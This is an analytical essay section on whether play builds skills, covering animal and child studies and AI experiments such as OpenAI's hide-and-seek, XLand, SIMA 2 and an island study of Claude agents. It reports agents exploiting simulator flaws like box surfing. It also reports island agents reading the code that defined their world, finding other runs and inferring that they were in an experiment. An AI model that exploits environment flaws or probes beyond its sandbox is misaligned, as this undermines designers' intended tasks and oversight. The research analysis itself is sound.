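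These difficulties do not explain every negative result. Caro's study of kittens shows that a study of modest size can detect large effects of early experience. The practice hypothesis could still be true if the benefits of play are small or come early, but the evidence does not support the stronger claim that play is how young animals learn to hunt and fight.

### Object play and tool use

An animal that plays with sticks or stones may learn something about them that is useful only when a new problem arises. Such learning comes closer than play fighting to a skill nobody set out to train, because the animal has no adult version of the task to rehearse.

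In a classic experiment published in 1945, Herbert Birch tested whether six young chimpanzees could use a tool to rake in food that was out of reach. Only two succeeded. One of them already had a habit of using sticks, and the other seems to have found the solution by accident. Birch then left sticks in the chimpanzees' enclosure for three days. They carried the sticks about, poked one another with them and used them to reach for things. When Birch repeated the test, all six solved it in well under a minute.

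Nobody had rewarded the chimpanzees for using the sticks or shown them how to rake. They had apparently learned in play that a stick extends their reach, and could use this to get food. But no comparison group went three days without sticks and then tried again. Some of the four that had failed might have succeeded at the second attempt anyway, because they had already spent time on the problem. The chimpanzees would also have explored the sticks a lot during the three days, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of exploration from those of play. If the result is real, it supports the idea that play brings a fairly quick and general benefit more than the idea that play is practice for a specific adult skill.

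Observations of wild orangutans point the same way, but less directly. *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context* compares two populations in Indonesia. At Suaq, where adults regularly use stick tools to feed, the young kept playing with objects to a later age than at Tuanan. One would expect this if object play prepared them for tool use. However, the young at Suaq may play with objects longer because they are copying the adults they see handling sticks. Nobody has shown that the most playful individuals become the best tool users.

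The evidence from stone play in macaques is less encouraging. Troops of Japanese macaques that people feed have gathered, rubbed and clacked stones together for decades, with no evident purpose. Leca has seen no sign that this helps them with tasks such as cracking nuts. Some long-tailed macaques in Thailand open shellfish with stones, so macaques are capable of such tasks. Familiarity with stones may make tool use more likely but not be enough to produce it, especially in monkeys that people feed.

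*The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters* reports a more direct test, on captive otters that lie on their backs and toss small stones between their paws. The researchers gave them puzzles with meat inside, including a screw-top medicine bottle and a stack of toy bricks. Frequent jugglers did not reach the meat sooner, which they should have done if juggling develops dexterity.

The researchers also compared Asian small-clawed otters, which extract crabs and shellfish with their paws, with smooth-coated otters, which mainly catch fish. Practice should matter more to the small-clawed otters, yet the two species juggled about equally often. Both juggled more when they were probably hungry. This fits poorly with the theory that animals play when they have resources to spare, and juggling before a meal may not be play at all. It might be closer to impatience to be fed.

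The otter study has the usual weakness of comparing animals that chose how much to play. Many of the otters were also adults, so any benefit to their dexterity may have come years earlier. Still, the study tested the skill that juggling would most plausibly improve and found no evidence of a benefit. Birch's experiment remains the best reason to think that object play can prepare an animal for a new problem, but it included only six chimpanzees.

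### Children's play and problem-solving

In 1976 Kathy Sylva, Jerome Bruner and Paul Genova reported an experiment much like Birch's, but with children aged three to five and a comparison group. The children had to join two sticks with a clamp to get a piece of chalk out of a box that was beyond their reach. Some first played freely with sticks and clamps for ten minutes. Others watched an adult demonstrate how a clamp works, and a third group did neither. About 40% of the children who had played solved the problem without help, roughly the same share as of those who had seen the demonstration. Only 8% of the third group did.

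The adults who tested the children knew which group each child was in, and they gave hints to those who got stuck. An adult who expected the players to do well might have unintentionally encouraged them more or offered them hints at better moments. The result therefore may not show that a few minutes of undirected play can teach as much as a lesson.

Tony Simon and Peter Smith tested this possibility in 1983 by using testers who did not know what the children had done beforehand. The advantage of play disappeared, and a study by Smith's group two years later did not find it either. The later studies also changed some of the comparisons, so the testers may not explain all of the original effect. Still, because the advantage disappeared under blind testing, the original result is no longer good evidence for it.

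The original comparison was ambiguous in any case, because the third group had not handled the sticks and clamps at all and may have done poorly because the materials were unfamiliar. To show that play in particular helps, a study would need a comparison group that handled the same objects for the same length of time in a less playful way.

In a 2013 review, Angeline Lillard and colleagues found similar problems throughout the research on pretend play, in which a child treats a banana as a telephone or acts out being a doctor. They considered whether pretend play is essential to some part of development, is one of several routes to the same result, or is a by-product of something else that helps children, such as a talkative parent or a good vocabulary. They found little evidence that it improves language, social skills or executive function (the ability to plan and to control impulses).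 In many of the positive studies, the testers knew which children had played, or the playing children had received more attention from adults.

The by-product in the third possibility is a narrower idea than the evolutionary one. A child might pretend because she is already good at imagining other people's thoughts, and pretending would then be a sign of the skill rather than its source. Comparing children who pretend more with those who pretend less cannot show whether pretending builds the skill or reflects it, and comparing playful and unplayful bear cubs has much the same problem.

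The review drew several published replies. Deena Weisberg, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff objected to searching for a single effect of play on its own, because play usually works together with other influences on a child. Caren Walker and Alison Gopnik argued that pretending is connected with the ability to reason about what would happen if things were different, an ability that many of the older studies had not measured. Both points are reasonable, and the second suggests a specific test, but neither is evidence that pretending more makes children better at anything.

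The evidence is better for guided play, in which an adult arranges the materials or asks questions that draw attention to a particular idea. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it as especially likely to help children learn. But the adult has decided what the child should learn, so the success of guided play is a reason for teachers to use games but weak evidence that children left to themselves would pick up the same skills.

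## The view that competition and exploration give AI agents unplanned skills

In guided play, an adult decides what the child should learn. Most reinforcement learning is similar, because a designer chooses a task and the agent learns whatever the task requires. Some researchers want agents that keep learning skills after any one task is finished, an aim they call open-ended learning. They have mostly tried making agents compete or rewarding them for finding anything new.

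### Why a fixed task may limit learning

Baker and colleagues argue that the description of a task limits what a lone agent can learn from it. An agent trained to carry a box to a marked spot has little room to improve once it does this reliably. A designer can write a harder task, but each new task needs its own reward rule or human demonstrations, which take time and money. Designers may not know how to write a reward rule for very complex skills.

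When a rival improves, the task changes for the other players. Baker and colleagues compare this with evolution, in which a successful new strategy in one organism forces its neighbours to adapt. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) write in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* that the surroundings can be very simple, such as a bare ring for wrestling, because most of the difficulty comes from the other players.

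This is a good argument that competition can keep up the pressure to learn, but a weaker one that the results will be useful, since competition favours only behaviour that helps an agent win and that the simulated world allows. Rivals may also cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, so it takes an experiment to find out whether they learn anything useful.

### Hide-and-seek

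Baker and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind at OpenAI in 2019. Their simulated arena had randomly placed walls and rooms, two ramps, and three to nine movable boxes. Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers. Agents could move, grab nearby objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

A game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96 the seekers could not move and nobody scored, so the hiders had time to run away or rearrange the arena. After that the usual points for seeing or staying out of sight applied, with none for touching, moving or locking an object. The strategies nevertheless went through six stages:

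| Stage | Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Few | Seekers chase, and hiders run away |
| Fort building | About 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them |
| Ramp use | About 100 million | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in |
| Ramp defence | About 110 million | Hiders first take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
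| Box surfing | About 380 million | Seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort |
| Surf defence | Later still | Hiders also lock all the boxes they are not using |

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, because it seemed to leave the seekers with no way into the fort, so box surfing and the defence against it surprised them. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had not known its environment supported some of these strategies.

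The agents got no reward for any of their object use, but only the last two stages were clearly unforeseen. Building a fort is a fairly obvious use for the lockable boxes and ramps that the designers had put into a game about staying out of sight.

In a variant of the game, the researchers scattered 50 pellets of food around the arena, gave the seekers points for collecting them, and took the same number of points from the hiders. Before the seekers began to move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, ready to fetch a box. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food instead.

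Competition alone was not enough to produce these strategies. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls from the main game, agents in teams of up to three reached only four stages. With one agent on each side and no walls, they reached two, and hiders carried boxes around as shields. Agents also failed to reach ramp defence when each training update used too little experience. With the same computing budget, they got beyond ramp use only when the part of the system that estimates future reward received information about the whole arena during training.

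The agents also needed a huge amount of practice. At one minute each, 380 million games would take more than 700 years of continuous play. Young animals that play for a few weeks or months cannot discover skills from nothing in this way. They may well need the inherited patterns that Groos emphasised, which leave much less to discover.

### Using the skills outside the game

Baker and colleagues used five tests to check whether the agents had learned anything from hide-and-seek that they could use elsewhere. The tests involved a single agent and the same kinds of objects as the game. In four of them, the researchers trained the hide-and-seek agents further on the new task. They compared these agents with some that had first trained on a novelty reward and others that started from scratch.

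| Test | What the agent has to do | How the hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear to the left or right, and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the novelty-trained agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both other groups |
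| Construction from a blueprint | Put a box on each of up to four marked sites | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Shelter construction | Surround a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as agents starting from scratch, but slightly slower to reach it |

In the counting test, the researchers left the agents' networks unchanged and trained only a small addition to read the answer from them. They ran most of the tests with only three separately trained sets of agents, so the small differences between groups are not very reliable.

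The shelter result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that play builds general skills. Hiders had built shelters in millions of games, but this gave them no advantage when they had to build one around a cylinder. OpenAI describes precise box placement as a latent skill that the agents could not use in other contexts without a lot more training. Baker and colleagues suggest that the skill was "entangled" with the rest of what the agents had learned. For instance, a hider's network might produce careful box placement only when there are signs that seekers are about to start moving, which would make the skill hard to use outside the game.

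Baker and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, but another of their results fits it well. They repeated the tests with copies of the agents saved at each of the six stages. On the two building tests, agents that had learned only to run and chase did about as well as agents that had gone on to use boxes and ramps. So any advantage the game gave on the blueprint test probably did not come from practice at building forts. The researchers think the agents were reusing more basic abilities, such as ways of representing where things are.

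The same comparison gives some evidence of a lasting general benefit. On lock and return, which requires an agent to remember where it started, performance rose with every stage, and agents from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first. More play did not improve every skill, however. Agents from the first stage counted better than any other group, and further play made them worse at it.

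### Rewards for novelty

Curiosity might produce unplanned skills more directly than competition does, because a curious agent can look for anything it has not seen before. Baker and colleagues tested this idea in the hide-and-seek arena by giving agents an intrinsic motivation instead of points for hiding or seeking.

Their main method was to count. Whenever an agent reached situation S, it received a reward of

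0.1 / √N(S)

where N(S) is the number of times it had been there. The first visit is worth 0.1, the hundredth 0.01 and the ten-thousandth 0.001.

The other main kind of novelty reward, given for prediction errors, works badly when something in the world is inherently unpredictable. If a television in the arena shows random static, the agent can never learn to predict the next pattern, so it can keep earning reward by sitting in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. A person would soon see that there was nothing to learn, but the agent is rewarded for its errors whether or not it could learn to avoid them.

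Baker and colleagues also tried random network distillation. A fixed network with random settings turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to produce the same list. The agent's reward is the squared difference between the two lists. The correct list for a given observation never changes, so the difference shrinks with practice and is usually larger for unfamiliar observations. This removes one source of noise because the second network doesn't have to predict the future, but a screen that never showed the same pattern twice could still attract the agent because each pattern would be new.

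The counting agents in the arena moved around and pushed boxes readily when the count covered only the boxes' positions. When the researchers added the boxes' rotation and speed, or counted everything the agents could observe, the agents moved around less and moved the boxes much less. This happened even though the researchers had started everything in one quarter of the arena to give the agents more to gain by exploring.

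This is probably because each added measurement multiplies the number of possible situations. The researchers divided each measurement into 30 bands. A box's position on the floor needs two measurements, which gives 900 combinations. Adding its rotation and its speed in two directions gives 30⁵, or about 24 million. The actual method compresses the combinations, so these figures only illustrate how fast the number grows. Nearly every situation is then new, whatever the agent does. The agent can earn almost as much reward by nudging a box as by carrying it across the arena, so it has no particular reason to carry it. Random network distillation, which its inventors designed for detailed observations, did only slightly better.

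A counting agent therefore behaves interestingly only if someone decides in advance which details are interesting. Baker and colleagues conclude that competition needs less of this guidance. That seems right, but the designers guided their competing agents in other ways, by choosing a game in which moving boxes was worthwhile and giving the hiders time to do it. Novelty-seeking agents also did better than the hide-and-seek agents at counting objects, so competition was not better on every measure.

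### Wrestlers in the wind

The hide-and-seek tests changed the task but kept the objects. Bansal and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to wrestle, then exposed them to gusts of wind. This is closer to what Špinka and colleagues have in mind when they suggest that play trains animals to recover from a loss of control.

A wrestler won by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring. The winner received 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000. In a draw, both lost 1,000. An untrained agent would almost never win by moving at random, so for roughly the first 10–15% of training the agents also earned points for basic actions such as standing up and staying near the centre. The researchers gradually reduced these points to zero.

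Different training runs produced different styles. Some wrestlers took a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In one run, a wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Nobody had rewarded these moves separately. When the researchers kept awarding the early points throughout training, the agents mostly just stood and moved towards the centre, and they usually lost to agents that had trained mainly on winning. This supports the argument that a detailed reward can limit what an agent learns.

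The choice of opponent mattered too. Humanoids that trained only against the latest version of their opponent won 25% of their matches against humanoids trained in other ways, while those that trained against versions from the whole second half of training won 63%. Agents that trained for a long time could also become good at beating one opponent but do poorly against others.

For the wind test, Bansal and colleagues removed the opponent and applied a sudden force every 50 steps, letting it die away in between. They compared the wrestler with a humanoid that had learned to walk on its own, over 200 trials of up to 500 steps. With the weakest gusts, the wrestler stayed up for 372 steps on average and the walker for 179. With gusts three times as strong, the wrestler averaged 123 steps and the walker 95.

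The wrestler had never encountered wind, so its skill did carry over to a new situation. But a gust is much like a shove, and the wrestler had often been shoved. The walker had learned to move forwards, which probably made it easier to topple than an agent that had learned to stay in place. Both agents received points for standing, so those points don't explain the difference. A fairer comparison would be with an agent trained alone to stand still while the simulator pushed it at random. If that agent withstood the wind equally well, the wrestler's advantage would come from having been pushed, and competition would be only one way to provide that experience.

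### Hundreds of thousands of games

If skills become tied to the game where an agent learns them, training on many games might help. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind tried this on a large scale in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). They trained agents in XLand, a simulated space where a program generates both the landscapes and the rules of the games.

The rules combine simple relations such as being near, on or holding something. A goal might be "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or see an opponent who is not holding the yellow one". Other players' goals may conflict with the agent's or match it. The agent earns a point for every step in which its goal is met, but it cannot observe the points and has to judge from what it sees whether the goal is met. One of the trained agents had played about 700,000 different games.

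The program selected games to suit each agent. Before using a game for training, it ran ten trials with the agent and ten with a player that acted at random. It kept the game only if the random player did badly and the agent reliably did better but seldom scored highly. As the agents improved, the games became more competitive and the opponents stronger, although nobody had set a schedule for this. When the researchers turned the selection off in one comparison, performance fell by about 65%.

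The first two generations of agents also trained with self reward-play, which rewarded them for achieving a goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. The ordinary reward had discouraged agents from disturbing anything, because they might already have been scoring without detecting it. After the same amount of training, agents that used self reward-play scored in many more of the games than agents that didn't. Later generations learned from these agents but trained on the ordinary reward.

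Stooke and colleagues tested the final agent on games they had kept out of training. It scored in 95% of them, and the researchers judged the rest to be impossible. Meeting the goal for just one step out of 900 counted as scoring, so the agent's median score is a better measure of how well it played. That median was 112% of a reference level that the researchers had estimated from the play of other trained agents.

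They also wrote 42 games by hand, including versions of capture the flag and hide-and-seek. The agent had never trained on hide-and-seek, yet it became better at both hiding and seeking as it trained on other games. But it had trained on games in which its goal was to see another player, so at least the seeker's role was partly familiar.

Some of the agent's behaviour in these tests looked like improvisation. In one game it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, which could not occur in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed leaning against the upper floor, used a device that freezes objects to hold the slab in place, and walked up it. In another game, it rearranged three coloured cubes for most of a minute until they met the goal, then left them alone.

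Stooke and colleagues call this tool use and experimentation, but they also suggest a simpler explanation, that the agent had learned to move objects around when it did not know what to do. The slab may have landed in a useful place by luck, much as one of Birch's chimpanzees seems to have discovered by accident how to rake in food. Still, the agent froze the slab once it was in place and then used it, which was a helpful response to a new situation even if it is not evidence of a plan. The agent failed when a game required several ramps.

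In another failure, the agent fell into a chasm and could not get out. The training worlds had contained no such traps, so it had not learned to avoid them. It also failed to lead a follower to a particular floor, because it did not test how the follower would react. Variety in training had made the agent much more flexible about the kinds of things that varied than about those that always stayed the same.

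Further training produced the clearest evidence of transfer. On a selection of the handwritten games, agents trained from scratch for 100 million steps, about half an hour, averaged 9% of the maximum score. The experienced agent reached 39% with no practice and 77% after the same half hour of training. It also learned to lead the follower. These gains are far larger than those of the hide-and-seek agents, which supports the idea that varied training produces more reusable skills. But XLand's tests were also closer to its training, since they used the same objects and stated their goals in the same form. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of competition from that of variety.

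In another test, the researchers let two agents choose between two equally convenient spheres, one of which would bring them into conflict. With more training, agents playing against copies of themselves increasingly chose the other sphere. This did not generally improve their scores, so the change is hard to explain by reward on the test itself. Presumably, avoiding conflict had brought more reward in other games and the agents carried the habit over.

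### Agents in generated worlds

By 2025, researchers could replace parts of the hand-built world with other AI models. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) started with an agent based on the company's Gemini model that had learned to play video games largely from recordings of people. The agent then practised in new places without further human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed tasks, and another watched video of the agent's attempts and scored them from 0 to 100. The agent learned from these scores.

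The agent did some of its practice in worlds created by Genie 3, a model that generates a scene from a description and updates it as the agent moves. The SIMA Team trained the agent on tasks in urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and tested it on tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones.

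The agent also practised in ASKA, a Viking survival game that it had not seen before. Its success rate on a fixed set of tasks rose from less than a quarter to 100%. The Gemini model that supplied the reward also judged these successes, so the agent might partly have learned to do whatever Gemini scored highly. In a second version of the training, Gemini chose the tasks too. The test that followed was more independent, because people gave the agent instructions and watched how far it got in the game. It built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original agent.

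These skills were new to the agent, but they were not unplanned in the way box surfing was. The researchers told Gemini to focus on skills that help a player progress, Gemini set particular tasks, and the agent was rewarded for doing them. The skills that carried over from streets to woodland were also mostly ones the training had exercised, such as finding things and walking to them.

Other recent systems direct the learning in similar ways. *Agent-World* (2026) presents a system that builds practice environments for agents that use software tools, looks for gaps in the agents' abilities and creates more tasks to fill them. The agents outperformed strong baselines across 23 benchmarks, and more varied environments helped. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) tests several methods of self-improvement on the model Gemma-4-31B. One method leaves more to the agent, as the model uses the screen to suggest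 something to try, attempts it and judges the result. But the suggestions come from the model's existing knowledge of such games, so it may be less likely to discover by chance something that nobody has thought of.

*RoboStriker* (2026) still trains humanoid boxers through self-play, but restricts them to choosing among movements learned beforehand instead of controlling every joint from scratch. Competition therefore teaches them when to use a movement, whereas Bansal's wrestlers also had to learn most of the movements. Starting with learned movements makes training easier, but presumably leaves fewer opportunities for strange new techniques.

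The supply of simulated worlds is still growing. In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced a successor to Genie 3 with sound and more advanced physics. Better physics matters because agents tend to find a simulator's errors.

### Skills that depend on a flaw

Box surfing works because of an oversight that lets agents in the hide-and-seek arena push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground. If an agent stands on a box and grips it, the box moves too. A person couldn't move a real box this way.

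Baker and colleagues list other exploits. Agents took advantage of small errors in the simulated physics, and hiders ran out of the arena while shielding themselves with boxes. The researchers regard these behaviours as unwanted and call for ways to build environments that prevent them. According to OpenAI, agents quite often find an unintended way to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

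A sceptic could therefore say that the surprising skills mostly come from software faults that the agents uncovered. In the main hide-and-seek game, this objection applies to both stages that surprised the researchers, surfing and surf defence, because surf defence is useful only if surfing is possible. Without the flaw that allows surfing, the researchers might have seen only the four stages they expected.

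One can reply that an exploit is still a learned skill. The seekers had to bring a box to a ramp, climb up, grip the box, steer it and jump off at the right place, without being rewarded for the separate steps. They learned to make good use of the only physics they had. An agent that can find one unnoticed weakness may also find others, and that ability would matter to designers even if box surfing were useless elsewhere.

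The reply is right that the agents learned something, but it doesn't show that they learned a general ability to find weaknesses. They found this weakness after hundreds of millions of games, and Baker and colleagues did not test whether agents that had learned to surf would find a different flaw faster than other agents. The sceptic's objection doesn't cover every case. Hiders who walled in the seekers before the food game started were exploiting rules that left the seekers helpless during the preparation period, and pushing a motionless opponent into a corner doesn't require faulty physics.

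To separate the skill in box surfing from the physics flaw it exploits, researchers could correct the flaw and continue the training. Seekers could no longer surf, but they might still bring boxes to locked ramps and look for another way to use them. If they did so sooner than seekers that had never surfed, they would have kept some of the skill after the flaw was fixed.

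## What AI agents learned when given no task

The seekers that learned to surf on boxes were trying to win a game. In 2026, Cloos and colleagues at MIT instead put AI agents on a simulated island with no score or opponent, left them there for thirty hours, and then tested what the agents could do.

These agents started with much more knowledge than the hiders and seekers, which began by moving at random. They ran on Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic language model already trained on a vast amount of human writing. The model did not change during the thirty hours, so an agent could keep what it learned only by writing it down.

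### Thirty hours on the island

The island has raised platforms, and the tallest is a column called the Spire. Twelve cubes, a rock and a ring lie around it at the start. The agent receives only a text list of every object's position, size and colour. It replies with one of six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place or throw. The model runs inside a coding assistant, so it can also write small programs that carry out a series of commands.

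Every hour, the software restored the island to its starting state and wiped the model's record of the session, keeping only a folder of files. The agent logged events in one file and kept techniques and facts about the island in another. At the start of each session, the model received all of the second file and one-line summaries from the first. Cloos and colleagues introduced the resets because agents that ran for several hours without a break became less active and often got stuck doing nothing.

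Thirteen agents started from identical conditions and spent their time very differently. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the earliest in its second hour and the last in its thirtieth. The Spire is too high to jump onto from the platform below, so five used the rock as a step and three used stacked blocks. Agent 9 spent most of an hour spelling its name in cubes, and later bowled the rock at ten blocks arranged as pins. Agent 12 did little except lay out pictures on the ground, including a butterfly, a sailboat and a Christmas tree. *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) describes another agent that lost the ring, the rock and a block over the island's edge. It built a "memorial" from four blocks and stood in the middle for the rest of the session.

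### Signs of play

Cloos and colleagues looked for four signs of play, which they took from writing about people and animals. One is that the player makes up its own rules. One agent surrounded a structure with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. Another sign is repetition with variation. Over many hours, an agent kept returning to a simple game of throwing and catching a block, adding new heights and extra objects until it was juggling. A third is make-believe. An agent arranged twelve blocks as a clock face and, at 16:00, went to stand in for the hour hand.

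The fourth sign is that the player pursues goals for their own sake, without being too attached to them. Cloos and colleagues' main example is an agent that recorded fifty rounds of juggling two blocks in 2.4 seconds. It then noticed that a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall, so its program must have been grabbing the blocks again just after letting go. The agent cancelled its record, added pauses, and completed ten real rounds in 30.7 seconds. Nobody had asked it to juggle, so it had no outside reason to be strict. But fixing a program that produces an impossible result is also part of a coding assistant's ordinary job.

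A language model searched the transcripts of the thirteen runs and found 495 episodes with at least one of the signs. The researchers told it that finding none would be acceptable, and required each episode to include some physical action. Even so, identifying make-believe depends heavily on what the agent wrote. For example, four blocks in a diamond counted as a memorial only because the agent called them one.

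Burghardt agrees that the behaviour meets some of his criteria, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The cognitive scientist Eunice Yiu is more doubtful. She thinks the agents may be playing, but that behaviour alone can't rule out that they are following the prompt or imitating people (quoted in Slashdot, *Left Alone With Nothing To Do, AI Agents Started Playing*, 2026). Cloos acknowledged that it could all be role-play, but replied that the play also helps the agents learn, according to RFID世界网's *AI独处30小时会自创游戏* (2026), a Chinese republication of the MIT Technology Review article.

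The reply is fair, but it doesn't answer Yiu's doubt. An actor who spent thirty hours playing a castaway on a real island would also learn his way around it. The agents' basketball and bowling surely came from human culture, but what they learned about the island could still be real.

The agents might also have behaved differently if they thought someone was watching. In early runs, some read the code that defined the island or found other runs in progress. Some worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. Cloos and colleagues then restricted each agent to its own island and files.

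### How much the instructions explain

The agents had no task, but they did have instructions. One of the starting files described each agent as a "naturally curious" one that got bored easily and loved exploring. Agents often stopped to wait for a reply, and then received an automatic message that read, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." A reader commented on Slashdot that the agents found something to do because the researchers had told them to.

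Cloos and colleagues tested part of this objection by running five more agents without the file about curiosity and with minimal other instructions. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is fairly good evidence that the agents did not need to be told to be curious, though five runs could easily miss a moderate difference.

However, the automatic message and the templates for the memory files stayed. The template for techniques and facts includes instructions to separate what the agent has verified from what it only suspects, and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. This gives an agent a reason to run experiments, whatever its personality. The researchers gave their later skill tests to the original thirteen agents, so it is unclear whether agents without the curiosity file would have learned as much.

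Other companies' models did much less with the same instructions, so the instructions were not enough by themselves. Of five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only one recorded building a tower. None of the five running on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 recorded laying out a pattern on the ground. The cause may be how the companies trained their models, but it may also be the coding assistant, which was different for each model. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5 on each sign of play over ten hours. Those scores are sums over all the episodes in a run, so a busier agent scores higher even if its play is no richer.

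Some similar projects give the agent more direction. According to Cloos and colleagues, *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) explicitly prompts an agent to propose its own tasks and examines the results qualitatively. In *I gave an AI a Body*, Clarke describes connecting an AI to a table of 900 motorised pins and asking it to figure out what to do with them. The MIT Media Lab reports that this agent began keeping a journal and files about its identity.

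In another experiment, the prompt gave agents no aim, not even survival, but the rules of the world could supply one. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put agents on a grid where moving uses 2 units of energy, finding food adds 50, and an agent whose energy falls below zero dies. On the island, by contrast, an agent that walks off the edge reappears at the starting point. It has safety and time to spare, which is when Burghardt's surplus resource theory predicts that animals will play. Adding hunger to the island would show whether the agents stop playing when energy runs short, as many animals do.

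### Tests against agents with no experience

After the thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each of the thirteen agents a series of goals, with one hour per goal in a fresh copy of the island. They gave the same goals to thirteen new agents that had the same model and starting instructions but only the templates in their memory files.

| Goal | Agents with 30 hours on the island | New agents |
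|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire as fast as possible, without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest possible tower | Similar heights, except that two agents managed only four blocks | Similar heights, all above four blocks |

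The difference in five-block towers is unlikely to be luck. If experience had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 8 against 2 would occur about 4% of the time. Experience clearly helped because almost all of the experienced agents had found a hidden technique, which is to throw the rock hard enough to produce new blocks. The twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so building a third requires this technique.

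New agents could also discover during the test that throwing the rock produced more blocks. One built two towers and concluded that twelve blocks were not enough for more. With time left, it tried other things and noticed a new block. It threw the rock again to check, got more blocks, and went on to build five towers. For this agent at least, thirty hours of experience would have saved time but not provided an ability it couldn't otherwise have gained. The same may be true of the tallest tower, since Cloos and colleagues suggest that an hour is long enough to learn to stack blocks.

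### Erasing a skill from an agent's memory

The experienced agents and the new ones differed only in their files, so the files must have caused the difference. To find out which parts mattered, Cloos and colleagues picked one thing an agent had learned and deleted every mention of it from the agent's two memory files. They then ran the original and edited versions five times each on all four goals.

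The researchers first deleted the rock technique from agent 2's files. The agent's median fell from six towers to two, the number that the original twelve cubes allow. Its scores on the other three goals did not change significantly, which suggests that the editing had not simply confused the agent, since that would probably have made it worse at everything.

Agent 7 knew the rock technique but was one of the weakest tower builders. Its notes contained a false belief that the command for placing a block could not stack blocks reliably, and that the agent should throw them into position instead. When the researchers deleted this belief, agent 7 built significantly taller towers. Notes like these could plausibly explain why two of the experienced agents had done worse than every new agent on this goal.

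With only five runs of each version, a difference counts as significant only if one version beats the other in roughly 23 of the 25 possible pairings of runs. The significant effects that Cloos and colleagues report are therefore substantial, but there could be modest changes on the other goals, where they found "no significant change". They also chose which agents to edit, and the five runs all repeat a single agent's history. The edits are strong evidence that a written note can carry a skill, but much weaker evidence about how often the other agents' skills depended on one note.

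### The throw that the designers did not know about

The Spire is 20 units high. When agent 1 stood on the ground and threw a block straight up as hard as it could, the block reached 19.55 units. A block thrown mid-jump goes much higher, and Cloos and colleagues did not know that their simulator allowed this.

In its sixth hour, Agent 1 tested how high it could throw a block by jumping first. It expected about 26 units and measured 32.24. It suspected that the block was picking up some of the agent's upward speed. If so, a block thrown on the way down should not go as high as one thrown from a standstill. It tried this and measured 16.27 units. In the next hour, it tried different timings and found that throwing 0.1 seconds after the jump sent the block to almost 44 units.

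The agent was right about the mechanism. The simulator sets the velocity of a thrown object to

v = s·d + 6·u + 0.35·b

where s is the chosen speed (at most 10), d is the direction of the throw, u points straight up, and b is the velocity of the agent's body. An agent standing still can therefore launch a block upwards at 16. If its body were rising at 10, to take an invented figure, the block would leave at 19.5. Height depends on the square of the launch speed, so the block would rise about half as far again.

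Six of the thirteen agents made this discovery and tested it, between the fifth and twenty-third hours. Some of the agents' other conclusions were less sound. Agent 1 called a delay of 0.1 seconds "OPTIMAL" without trying anything shorter. The island has no air, but another agent concluded that the ring flew farther than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape.

Nobody rewarded or foresaw the throw. It relies on a line of code that GPT-5.5 deliberately added when the researchers had it program the island, whereas box surfing exploits a flaw. The throw also resembles real physics, since a ball thrown from a moving car keeps the car's speed. A model that has read about physics could recognise the effect quickly after seeing a strange result, as agent 1 did. Its thirty free hours gave it the chance to see such a result.

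Cloos and colleagues also erased this throwing technique from agent 1's files. The agent's median time to land a block on the Spire then rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. It still usually landed one within the hour, so it presumably worked out the throw again or found another way. It also got more objects onto the Spire than before, probably because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which is slower but more reliable. The note about the throw, though accurate, had made the agent worse at getting many objects onto the Spire.

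### Play, exploration or practice

The new agents had spent no time on the island, and thirty hours of almost any activity might have produced better results than none. To show that agents learn more from play than from directed practice, Cloos and colleagues would have to compare it with thirty hours of such practice, such as building towers or throwing blocks at the Spire. Their suggestion that some abilities may need "something closer to a childhood" goes well beyond what their comparison can support.

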